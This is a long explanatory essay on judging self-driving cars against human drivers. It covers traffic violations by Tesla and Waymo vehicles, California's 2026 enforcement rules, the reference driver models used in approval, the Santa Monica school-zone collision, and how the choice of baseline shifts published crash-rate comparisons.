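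3. People tolerate common human offences because drivers are fallible and the police can't catch them all. Neither reason applies to a company that can correct a whole fleet with a software update.
4. So the fact that most people commit an offence is no reason to let a machine commit it.

Repetition matters less to this argument than one might expect. Suppose each rolling stop has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone. A person who rolls through five stop signs a day would injure someone about once in 550 years. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, each rolling through 50 a day, would injure someone about every five days, but so would 40,000 such people, because they would make the same number of rolling stops.

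The company can prevent injuries more easily than anyone could by trying to change human drivers. It can make its cars stop properly by next week, which nobody could get 40,000 people to do, and it can estimate how many people it will injure if it does nothing. A spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), quoted in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, took a similar view, saying that "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

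Shared software can also make many cars fail at once, which Koopman and Widen think human drivers are unlikely to do. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers rang the company 31 times to get cars moved, and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

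The argument rules out only the excuse that everyone commits the same offence. A developer could still defend an offence on other grounds, for instance by arguing that a car keeping to the speed limit is in danger from faster traffic.

### Tesla's rolling stops and "Mad Max"

In 2022 Tesla recalled over 50,000 cars to stop its driver assistance software from rolling through stop signs. Many people do the same on quiet streets. A San Francisco resident quoted in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) says she makes rolling stops, but only when it is safe. Koopman and Widen take the recall as a sign that regulators want computer drivers to obey traffic law even where the designers think it is safe not to. The case closely fits the argument from design, because one company controlled how all the cars behaved and could remove the rolling stops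 from every one.

The dispute over speeding is less clear-cut, because Tesla's customers choose how aggressively the car drives. In October 2025 the company revived a driving profile called "Mad Max" for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that drives under the owner's supervision. Tesla had first offered a mode of that name in 2018. It said the new one has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Soon there were reports of cars in this mode speeding and rolling through stop signs.

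The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, asked Tesla for information and said that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law. Tesla did not immediately answer questions from Reuters. Shepardson, the Reuters reporter, noted that Tesla had instead reposted a message that praised the mode for weaving through traffic and recommended it to people running late.

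NHTSA had opened a wider investigation earlier that month, covering 2.9 million Teslas with FSD. It had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a car ran a red light and then crashed. In that investigation, the agency partly blamed the software, which it said had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws".

In Mad Max mode, software that Tesla wrote chooses the car's speed. Tesla could reply that almost any car will break the speed limit if its driver presses the pedal, but in an ordinary car the driver chooses each speed. A driver who selects Mad Max consents to the speeding and shares responsibility for it, but Tesla still designed the software to speed.

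No supervising driver can be blamed for how Tesla's Robotaxis drive, because the software performs the whole driving task. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed through active school zones. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, describes the evidence as small, consisting of three social media videos and four incidents, with no crashes or injuries. The agency estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

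### Waymo's change of style

Waymo's robotaxis used to be known for being too polite. In 2025 Chris Ludwick, a senior product director, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Ludwick said Waymo needed this to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One regular passenger remembered waiting several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now thinks Waymos get around as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass other cars closely enough to alarm her.

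Other people were less pleased. A pedestrian said that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. Another Waymo set off from a four-way stop with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. In September 2025 two police officers in San Bruno watched a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. They pulled it over, and a Waymo operator apologised through a loudspeaker. The officers couldn't issue a ticket because Californian law at the time didn't allow one for a car without a driver.

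The evidence that Waymos make rolling stops is weak. It comes from a San Francisco resident repeating what a friend told her, and Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. The company would not discuss individual offences, but it did defend one kind of rule-breaking, crossing a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck.

"Designed in" can therefore cover both intended and unintended behaviour. Waymo intends its cars to cross the line in that situation, but presumably did not intend the U-turn. An unintended offence deserves less blame, but the software could repeat it at every similar junction until Waymo corrects it.

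### California's answer

California approved new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. Since 1 July, under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), officers who observe an alleged traffic violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car's driving put people in clear danger. The DMV can then ask for video and for records of the car's speed, braking and steering.

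The notice carries no set penalty, and according to the State Assembly's paper, it is unclear what the DMV will do with one. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may depend on the company to report its own offence. DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, describes human drivers and driverless cars as living in "two different legal realities". A human driver would pay a fine and eventually lose their licence.

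Fines alone might not change much. Waymo's cars received more than 8,300 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines came to nearly $1 million, or roughly $12,000 a week, a small cost for a company that now provides over half a million rides a week across the country. The count doesn't show that Waymos park worse than people do, since the service was also growing quickly.

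The California DMV's stronger power is over permits. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke them, but its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists narrower restrictions, on fleet size, location, speed and weather.

In November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the DMV's complaint of "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over the problem, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over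 risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026).

Waymo says that the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The DMV still acted over a specific, repeated fault, despite the company's good average.

### When obeying the rules causes trouble

Following rules strictly can also cause problems. If a delivery truck blocks the lane beside a double yellow line, a car that never crosses the line may wait there until the truck leaves, holding up the traffic behind it. Ludwick points out that the rules conflict here, because drivers should neither cross the line nor obstruct traffic. A human would go around the truck, so Waymo's cars now do the same.

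Koopman and Widen think companies that find a traffic law too restrictive should lobby to change it instead of breaking it. For example, a legislature could allow any driver to cross the centre line to pass a stationary vehicle when the oncoming lane is clear. A self-driving car that did this would then be following a fixed rule, and it wouldn't matter how many people do the same.

But legislators can't foresee every conflict, and a developer has to program something for the ones they miss. Asking what a sensible human would do is a reasonable way to decide. This brings back a human baseline, though only for cases the rules don't settle, and that baseline is closer to the careful driver than to the typical one.

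Fixed rules can punish excessive caution as well as recklessness. From 2028 Californian authorities will be able to fine companies up to $10,000 when their cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). DeGeurin mentions a report that as many as five Waymos blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting in Austin. In July 2026 NHTSA said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026).

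Critics also say that a car which follows every rule surprises the drivers behind it. The State Assembly's paper cites an analysis in which 58 per cent of the automated-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Many of these collisions may have little to do with obeying rules. NHTSA investigated Cruise's robotaxis for braking too hard, which no traffic law requires without a reason, and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. Waymo says its cars make full stops, yet Teoh and colleagues found that they were hit from behind less often than cars driven by humans. The case against strict obedience is stronger for speed limits, because a car that keeps to the limit may be much slower than the traffic around it.

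Obeying the law is not enough for safety. Koopman and Widen give an example based on a real crash, in which a robotaxi turns left across the path of a speeding driver, expecting that driver to turn off. The driver goes straight instead, and the robotaxi stops in the driver's lane, where they collide. The speeding driver may be more at fault, but a cautious driver in the robotaxi's place would have waited. Koopman and Widen therefore want safety figures to include all crashes, whoever is to blame.

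### Koopman's objections to net risk

Many people in the industry would judge automated cars by net risk, meaning the total harm they cause compared with human drivers. A German government ethics commission adopted a version of this standard in 2017, saying that regulators should license only automated systems expected to cause less harm than human driving. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, accept this only as a minimum.

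One of Koopman and Widen's objections to a human baseline concerns negligence. A human driver who ran a red light and killed a pedestrian on a crossing would probably be found negligent, however many years they had driven safely. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and they think the same should apply to an automated fleet that has halved road deaths. If one of its cars killed a pedestrian in this way, they would hold the manufacturer responsible.

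They also object to shifting risk from one group to another. They quote Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall. A European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles similarly said that no category of road user should face more harm than before.

A third problem, called a risk subsidy, is that a good overall safety record can hide a bad driver. If a company adds automatic emergency braking to its cars along with a computer driver that is worse than a person, the cars might still crash less than the older cars on the road, though they would crash even less if people drove them.

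The best answer to the point about negligence is that punishing a company for a crash and banning its cars are separate decisions. A court can make the manufacturer pay for every death its software negligently causes, with no discount for lives saved elsewhere, and still leave the cars on the road because withdrawing them would lead to more deaths. Koopman and Widen's comparison with criminal law supports the liability but not a ban. They could fairly reply that states also take licences away from dangerous drivers, but that makes the roads safer, and banning a fleet that crashes much less than the people who would replace it may not.

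Shifting risk from one group to another is harder to defend. In Goodall's example, keeping the vehicles off the road would save 100 pedestrians, but 1,000 car occupants would die. Most people are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes car occupants, so they could reasonably prefer fewer deaths in total. But if the vehicles were allowed, people who seldom travel by car would face most of the extra danger and get little of the benefit, and compensation after a crash is a poor remedy. A regulator can avoid the dilemma if the developer can fix the fault quickly, as Tesla could with its rolling stops.

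Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than comparable human drivers would have, which suggests that its cars have not shifted risk onto pedestrians as a whole. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such totals are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing. They also give little information about smaller groups. Koopman and Widen's list of people who might be put at greater risk begins with road workers, who are most exposed when a car drives into a construction zone.

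Waymo had not solved that problem after two rounds of corrections, so California had to tolerate it or restrict the cars. The state banned them from freeways but left them on ordinary streets, where most of their safety record comes from. If Waymo's cars are as safe on freeways as elsewhere, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. However, Waymo had carried the public on California freeways only since November 2025, with a break of over two months, so its overall crash rate is weak evidence about freeway safety. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, whether or not they crash less than people do.

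## Whether a careful driver can be modelled and checked

To hold a machine to the standard of a careful driver, an approval authority has to know what that driver would have done in a particular emergency. Nobody can put a real person through the same near-collision twice, so engineers run a mathematical model of a driver, called a reference driver model, in a simulation of the event. If the model avoids the crash, they assume that a careful human driver would have avoided it too.

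UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers automated lane keeping, contains two models of a careful driver. It applies them to three kinds of emergency: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. A crash counts as preventable if the model driver would avoid it, and an automated car must avoid every preventable crash. The authority therefore uses the models to decide which crashes to excuse.

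### A driver with fixed delays

The first model driver can only brake. It ignores a car in the next lane that stays within a "wandering zone" of 0.375 metres either side of its lane's centre, since nobody drives perfectly straight. When the other car's centre leaves that zone, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below 2 seconds. The braking builds over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared, which is harder than the threshold researchers used to search for crashes in SHRP 2.

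Suppose the model driver is doing 100 km/h when a car 14 metres ahead in the next lane, doing 80 km/h, starts to move across. The 14-metre gap is an invented figure. The closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second.

| Time (seconds) | What happens | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The other car's centre leaves the wandering zone | 14.0 m |
| 0.4 | The model driver has perceived the risk | 11.8 m |
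| 1.15 | Time to collision is 1.4 seconds, so braking starts | 7.6 m |
| 1.75 | Braking reaches full force; speed is 92 km/h | 4.7 m |
| 2.18 | Both cars are doing 80 km/h | 4.0 m |

The model driver avoids a crash, so an automated car would have to avoid one too. The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before the model driver brakes and by another 3.6 metres during braking, so the model driver needs a starting gap of 10 metres. With 9 metres it would crash, and the authority could excuse an automated car that also crashed.

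The two-second condition fits badly with the idea of a careful driver. At this closing speed, the gap shrinks by 11 metres in two seconds. If the other car pulled in 30 metres ahead, the model driver would carry on at 100 km/h until the gap was down to 11 metres, a headway of 0.4 seconds, and then brake hard. Even the teenagers in Beale and Ali's data drove less than 4 per cent of their miles at headways under half a second.

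### A driver who brakes in proportion

The second model uses fuzzy logic, which replaces yes-or-no thresholds with scores between 0 and 1. It first checks whether the other car, at its current sideways speed, will reach the model driver's path before the model driver has passed. If so, it calculates two danger scores.

The proactive score measures whether the gap is long enough to stop in if the other car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the model driver responds after 0.75 seconds. With the model driver at 100 km/h and the other car at 80, the score is zero above 86 metres, the gap the model driver needs when braking at a "comfortable" 4 metres per second squared. It reaches 1 at 52 metres, the gap needed when braking at 6. The critical score measures whether a collision is imminent at the cars' present speeds, and in this example it stays at zero until the gap shrinks to 8 metres.

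While the critical score is zero, the model brakes in proportion to the proactive score, up to 4 metres per second squared. When the critical score rises above zero, braking increases towards 6.

In the example above, suppose the other car moves sideways at 1 metre per second. The second model detects the danger as soon as the movement starts, rather than when the car leaves the wandering zone. It brakes nearly 0.8 seconds before the first model, about half as hard, and ends up 7 metres behind the other car instead of 4.

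The same formula makes the model driver very sensitive. For ordinary cars in lanes 3.5 metres wide, a car 50 metres ahead triggers braking at 4 metres per second squared if it drifts towards the model driver at as little as 16 centimetres per second. A car drifting that slowly may just be wandering in its lane. The Los Angeles study of following gaps treated braking that hard as a sign of a safety-critical event.

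One regulation therefore describes the same competent and careful driver in two ways. In this example, one version can start to respond at 86 metres, while the other never brakes before 11 metres.

### Testing both models on real near-crashes

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) compared both models with drivers who had faced real cut-ins. It started with 685 events, all but three of them near-crashes, from SHRP 2, an American study of volunteers' everyday driving.

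Researchers on an earlier project did most of the selection. They had time to review only the first 209 of the near-crashes with complete data, and they kept 51. They dropped events at very low speed, on bends or with poor data, those that did not look dangerous, and those in which the driver was distracted or had steered instead of braking. Olleja and colleagues then reduced the 51 to 38, removing 11 because the video was too poor or something hid part of the other car, and two because they could not tell when the driver had started to brake.

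For each event, they drew boxes by hand around the other car in the video to work out its path, and used the radar to correct the distances. They took the human's response to begin when the human's car was slowing by 0.2 metres per second squared. From that moment they held that car's speed constant, as if the driver had done nothing, until each model took over by braking. The other car always followed its original path.

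With no response, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. In the other 14, the cars would have missed each other anyway.

| | Human drivers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median timing compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

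The first model braked later than the human in 27 of its 34 events and crashed in three where the human had avoided a crash. In all three, the other car was moving sideways fast. After a car leaves the wandering zone, the first model waits at least 1.15 seconds before braking. A car drifting at half a metre per second has barely crossed the line by then, but one moving at 2 metres per second is already in front. People respond faster when the danger is more urgent, but the model's minimum wait stays the same.

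The second model braked earlier than the human in 28 of 38 events, and in five of them by more than two seconds. It once braked for a car still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues note that Mattas and colleagues, who developed this model, found similar behaviour in everyday German traffic, where it often reacted to cars that never left their lane.

A model that brakes too early can set a stricter standard than a careful human could meet. This fault is less obvious than crashing, particularly because the regulation uses the model only to judge emergencies, not to drive cars. Suppose another car drifts slightly, then swerves across two seconds later. The second model has already slowed for the drift and avoids a collision, so the crash counts as preventable, although a careful human might have ignored the drift and been unable to avoid the swerve. A regulator might be happy to demand that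 of a machine, even though it would no longer be a human standard.

The sample is small and heavily selected, and it can't show how either model compares with people who steer to avoid a crash. It also excludes events in which the human driver crashed, so a model exactly as good as these drivers might still do worse than them, by crashing in an event that one of them escaped by luck. But this selection probably doesn't explain the first model's three crashes, because people crashed in only three of the original 685 events.

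The volunteers were not especially careful drivers either. Two thirds of those in the sample were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was about average or somewhat worse. A careful driver would probably have braked earlier than they did, which makes the first model look worse and the second somewhat better. Because SHRP 2's triggers mostly picked up hard reactions, someone who saw the cut-in coming and eased off the accelerator would probably not appear in the data.

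### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo has built a model of a reference driver, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict), whose response time varies with the situation. Waymo (2022) explains that a driver reacts quickly when the car ahead brakes abruptly and more slowly when the danger builds gradually. Analysts mark when a situation first becomes surprising and when the surprising evidence is complete. A statistical model, fitted to recordings of attentive people in crashes and near-crashes, converts that interval into a response time. NIEON then brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, with or without a swerve.

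Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how Waymo uses NIEON, its model of an attentive driver, as a pass mark. New software must do at least as well as NIEON in each group of similar emergencies, but need not match it in every emergency. Kusano and colleagues point out that no real driver performs at NIEON's level, since everyone looks away sometimes. The model also has an advantage no human has, because the engineers simulate braking, swerving left and swerving right, and count the best result.

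In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo tested the model on real crashes. They began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and an engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them. In simulation, they substituted Waymo's software for drivers who had to respond to someone else's surprising move. There were 39 such cases, but in three the car was hit from behind and could have done nothing to avoid the crash.

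In 20 of the other 36, the Waymo avoided the crash without an emergency manoeuvre. In the remaining 16, NIEON prevented 10 crashes (62.5 per cent) and Waymo's software prevented 12 (75 per cent). NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent and the software reduced it by 93 per cent, a difference due mainly to the software's earlier response.

A difference of two crashes is small, and Waymo supplied the software, the simulator and the model driver. The 20 crashes avoided without an emergency are more informative. They are most of the 32 that the Waymo avoided altogether, and NIEON can't be used to assess that part of the Waymo's driving, because the model takes over the car at the speed the Waymo was already going. In one case the original driver was travelling just below the speed limit and the Waymo drove at the limit. NIEON started at the higher speed, could not slow down enough,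 and had a slightly higher injury risk than the human had.

Scanlon and colleagues state this limitation clearly and suggest a separate model for how well a driver stays out of emergencies. When Waymo later cited its model in public, the limitation became the main point of dispute.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from the car and the school. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph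 zone. The girl fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. The company said that, in its peer-reviewed model, a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph, and that the difference demonstrated its safety benefit.

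Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that Waymo compared its car with the wrong human. He says a careful driver would already have slowed down, expecting children to run out from behind vehicles outside a school at drop-off time. He also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and similarly asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution".

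Waymo's claim about reaction speed may well be right, but approach speed mattered at least as much. If the car and the model human both braked at 8.3 metres per second squared, the car hit the girl at 6 mph rather than 14 mph because it braked about a quarter of a second sooner. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so the distance in which the Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph would have stopped it completely from just under 16 mph (17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9). On these rounded figures, a Waymo still doing the 15 mph of the zone it had just left would have stopped just short of her. To stop in time, the model human would have had to be doing about 10 mph, or slightly more because a slower car also covers less ground before its driver reacts.

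In Waymo's defence, the car was already travelling well below the limit, at 17 mph. It may have been driving cautiously, or it may still have been speeding up after its recent turn from a stop sign. Koopman acknowledges he doesn't know whether it had adapted to the school traffic. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the regulator, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

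*Better Than Whom?* (2026), from the newsletter Changing Lanes, is sympathetic to Koopman but raises a problem of hindsight. Two professional drivers might pass the same school at different speeds and neither be thought wrong. If people decide how much caution was reasonable only after a crash, they can always say that the car should have been more careful, and no company could ever be cleared. The article replies that the warning signs in Santa Monica were obvious beforehand to any experienced driver. It suggests firm rules for places where the danger is easy to specify, such as school zones during drop-off. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the car perceived and did, and regulators would state in advance that a bad outcome does not prove fault.

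This seems a sensible division, but someone still has to choose the speed and where the zone ends.

### Modelling anticipation

Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON, in June 2026. The company says ReD can model a competent driver's last-second reactions as well as how the driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts. It runs without human annotators, so Waymo can apply it to thousands of scenarios.

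*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes a model driver that repeatedly predicts several ways the situation could develop. It compares them with preferred outcomes, such as keeping its speed, staying in its lane and leaving a safe margin. As long as events roughly match its expectations, it continues with its plan. When enough surprise has built up, it considers new combinations of braking and steering and picks the one with the best expected result.

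The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car ahead braking and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. With the same settings, the model closely reproduced how people in a driving simulator responded to a third situation, in which a car at a junction fails to give way. This is better evidence than exists for either UN model, because the third situation was not used to fit the model. But none of the three situations involved a pedestrian hidden behind a vehicle.

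A hidden child is also a harder case for this kind of model. The researchers made the model driver assume that other road users will follow the rules until there is evidence that they won't, so that it wouldn't brake at every small drift. A child who runs into the road breaks those rules, and there is no evidence that she will until she appears. The model would slow down in advance only if someone gave it a different expectation for streets near schools and a strong enough preference for safety over keeping its speed.

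Recordings of drivers passing schools at drop-off time could show how much people usually slow down, but not how much a careful driver should. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least examine the choices built into the model, as Olleja and colleagues did with the UN models.

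## How the choice of human baseline changes crash comparisons

Most published claims that automated cars are safer than people rely on crash records, not on a model driver. Waymo makes the best-known claim. It reports that, up to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company's published rates show how it gets there:

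1. Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in about 183 crashes in which somebody was hurt, whoever was at fault, or 0.67 per million miles.
2. The human benchmark, meaning the crash rate Waymo calculates for people driving in the same places, is 3.77 per million miles.
3. At that rate, people would have had about 1,024 such crashes in 271.3 million miles.
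4. The difference is 841 crashes, or 82 per cent of 1,024.

The first step is mostly counting, but the benchmark depends on a series of decisions. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) explain the main ones in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*. They all worked for Waymo, though their data are public and some of their choices are unfavourable to the company.

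The most basic decision is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 per million miles. Those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 per million miles. A company counts how often its own cars crash, so it needs to compare them with the vehicle rate. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, the same rate as an automated car that crashes once in 100 miles. Scanlon and colleagues found five earlier publications that used the crash rate for people and the vehicle rate for machines, which makes human drivers look much safer than they are.

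### Which crashes count

A federal rule called the Standing General Order requires companies to report their automated cars' crashes to NHTSA. Until June 2025 this included almost any contact that caused damage. In 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo has reported (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. People rarely call the police about such minor collisions, so few appear in human crash records.

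Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. To get that figure, they read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes, maybe or no, and counted "maybe" as reportable. The table uses their counts to apply three possible rules to the same 50 million driverless miles.

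| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported incidents | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% fewer |

The first row is unfair to Waymo because it compares all of the company's crashes, however minor, with only those human crashes that were reported to the police. Choosing between the other two rows takes judgement, and Teoh and colleagues chose the one less favourable to Waymo. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68 per cent of the "yes" cases, 42 per cent of the "maybe" cases and 16 per cent of the rest.

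Reading hundreds of reports is slow, so researchers often use an objective threshold instead, such as an injury or an airbag deployment. Another common threshold, whether a vehicle was towed, makes robotaxi crashes look more serious than they were, because fleet operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself even if a person could have driven it home. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, even though the automated car was usually the one standing still when the other hit it.

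### Crashes that people never report

NHTSA estimates that people don't report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Scanlon and colleagues divide the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. Without this correction, the benchmark of 3.77 would be about 2.6, and Waymo's crash rate would be 74 per cent below the benchmark instead of 82 per cent.

The correction for unreported crashes is much less certain when the damage is minor. NHTSA estimates that 60 per cent of damage-only crashes go unreported, which gives a national rate of 8.9 crashed vehicles per million miles on ordinary streets. Another estimate, based on the SHRP 2 recordings, is that 84 per cent go unreported, which gives a rate of 19.8. The choice of estimate could therefore halve or double a machine's apparent performance relative to people on minor crashes. Scanlon and colleagues recommend comparing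 more serious outcomes, for which reporting is more complete.

Waymo makes no such correction to its benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries, although some of these crashes go unreported too. San Francisco's health department compared hospital and police records and found no police report for 39 per cent of severely injured vehicle occupants. The uncorrected benchmarks therefore probably understate Waymo's advantage. Its cars still had 82 per cent fewer airbag crashes than the benchmark, so correcting for unreported crashes can't be the main reason for its good result on injuries.

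### The same city, four benchmarks

Crash rates vary greatly from place to place. After correcting for unreported crashes, Scanlon and colleagues estimated 1.76 injury crashes per million miles nationally and 5.82 in San Francisco. A robotaxi that drives only in San Francisco would look worse than the national average even if it drove exactly like local drivers.

Road type also affects the comparison. For most of these miles, Waymo's cars stayed off freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Including freeways in the human benchmark would lower it by about a sixth nationally and a quarter in San Francisco. Crash rates vary within a city too, so Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which are usually the busier ones.

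Even when these adjustments are reasonable, they can have a very large effect. The table compares Waymo's San Francisco injury rate, 0.67 per million miles, with four published human rates for the city or its surroundings.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Police reports, San Francisco urban area (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.27 | 47% fewer |
| Police reports, San Francisco county (Scanlon and colleagues) | 3.98 | 83% fewer |
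| The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 5.82 | 88% fewer |
| Waymo's current benchmark, also weighted by where its cars drive | 6.71 | 90% fewer |

The lowest benchmark is less than a fifth of the highest. The largest step is between the first two rows, probably because the wider urban area includes quiet suburbs. The first row also understates Waymo's advantage, because the company's rate of 0.67 includes injuries too slight for most people to report. When Teoh and colleagues left those out, Waymo's rate fell to 0.31, 76 per cent below the human rate in that row. Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate in every row, but a company with a weaker record could look better or worse than human drivers depending on which row it used.

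For crashes of all kinds, Teoh and colleagues found a much smaller advantage in San Francisco (35 per cent) than in Phoenix (76 per cent). Gaps in the Californian records may explain part of the difference, because some police forces there send the state only some of their damage-only crashes, or none. In the San Francisco data, 53 per cent of recorded human crashes involved an injury, against 29 per cent in Phoenix. Crashes in San Francisco are unlikely to be almost twice as dangerous, so many minor human crashes are probably missing from the Californian figures, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are.

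### Night driving, newer cars and empty seats

Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper's objection that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Time of day is one reason equivalent trips are hard to find. Crash rates are higher late at night, but official mileage figures are annual averages, so neither Waymo nor Teoh and colleagues could adjust for the hour. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, the human benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

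Vehicle age has the opposite effect. Waymo's cars are fairly new, and the benchmark includes old cars without modern safety features. An insurance study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested how much this matters. It counted liability claims, which other people make against a driver's insurer, over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo summarises the results:

| Waymo compared with | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
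|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

Comparing Waymo with newer cars instead of all cars barely changes the result, even though the two groups differ. If Waymo had 8 per cent as many injury claims as all cars and 10 per cent as many as newer ones, the newer cars had about a fifth fewer claims than average. A self-driving car that was only 10 per cent better than average would therefore be worse than a person driving a recent model. Some of the newer cars' advantage may come from the people who buy them rather than from the cars.

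Insurance claims avoid some of the underreporting in police reports, because people who want compensation have a reason to come forward. But a liability claim usually means that someone blames the driver, whereas Waymo's crash rates include every crash, even when another car hits a stationary Waymo.

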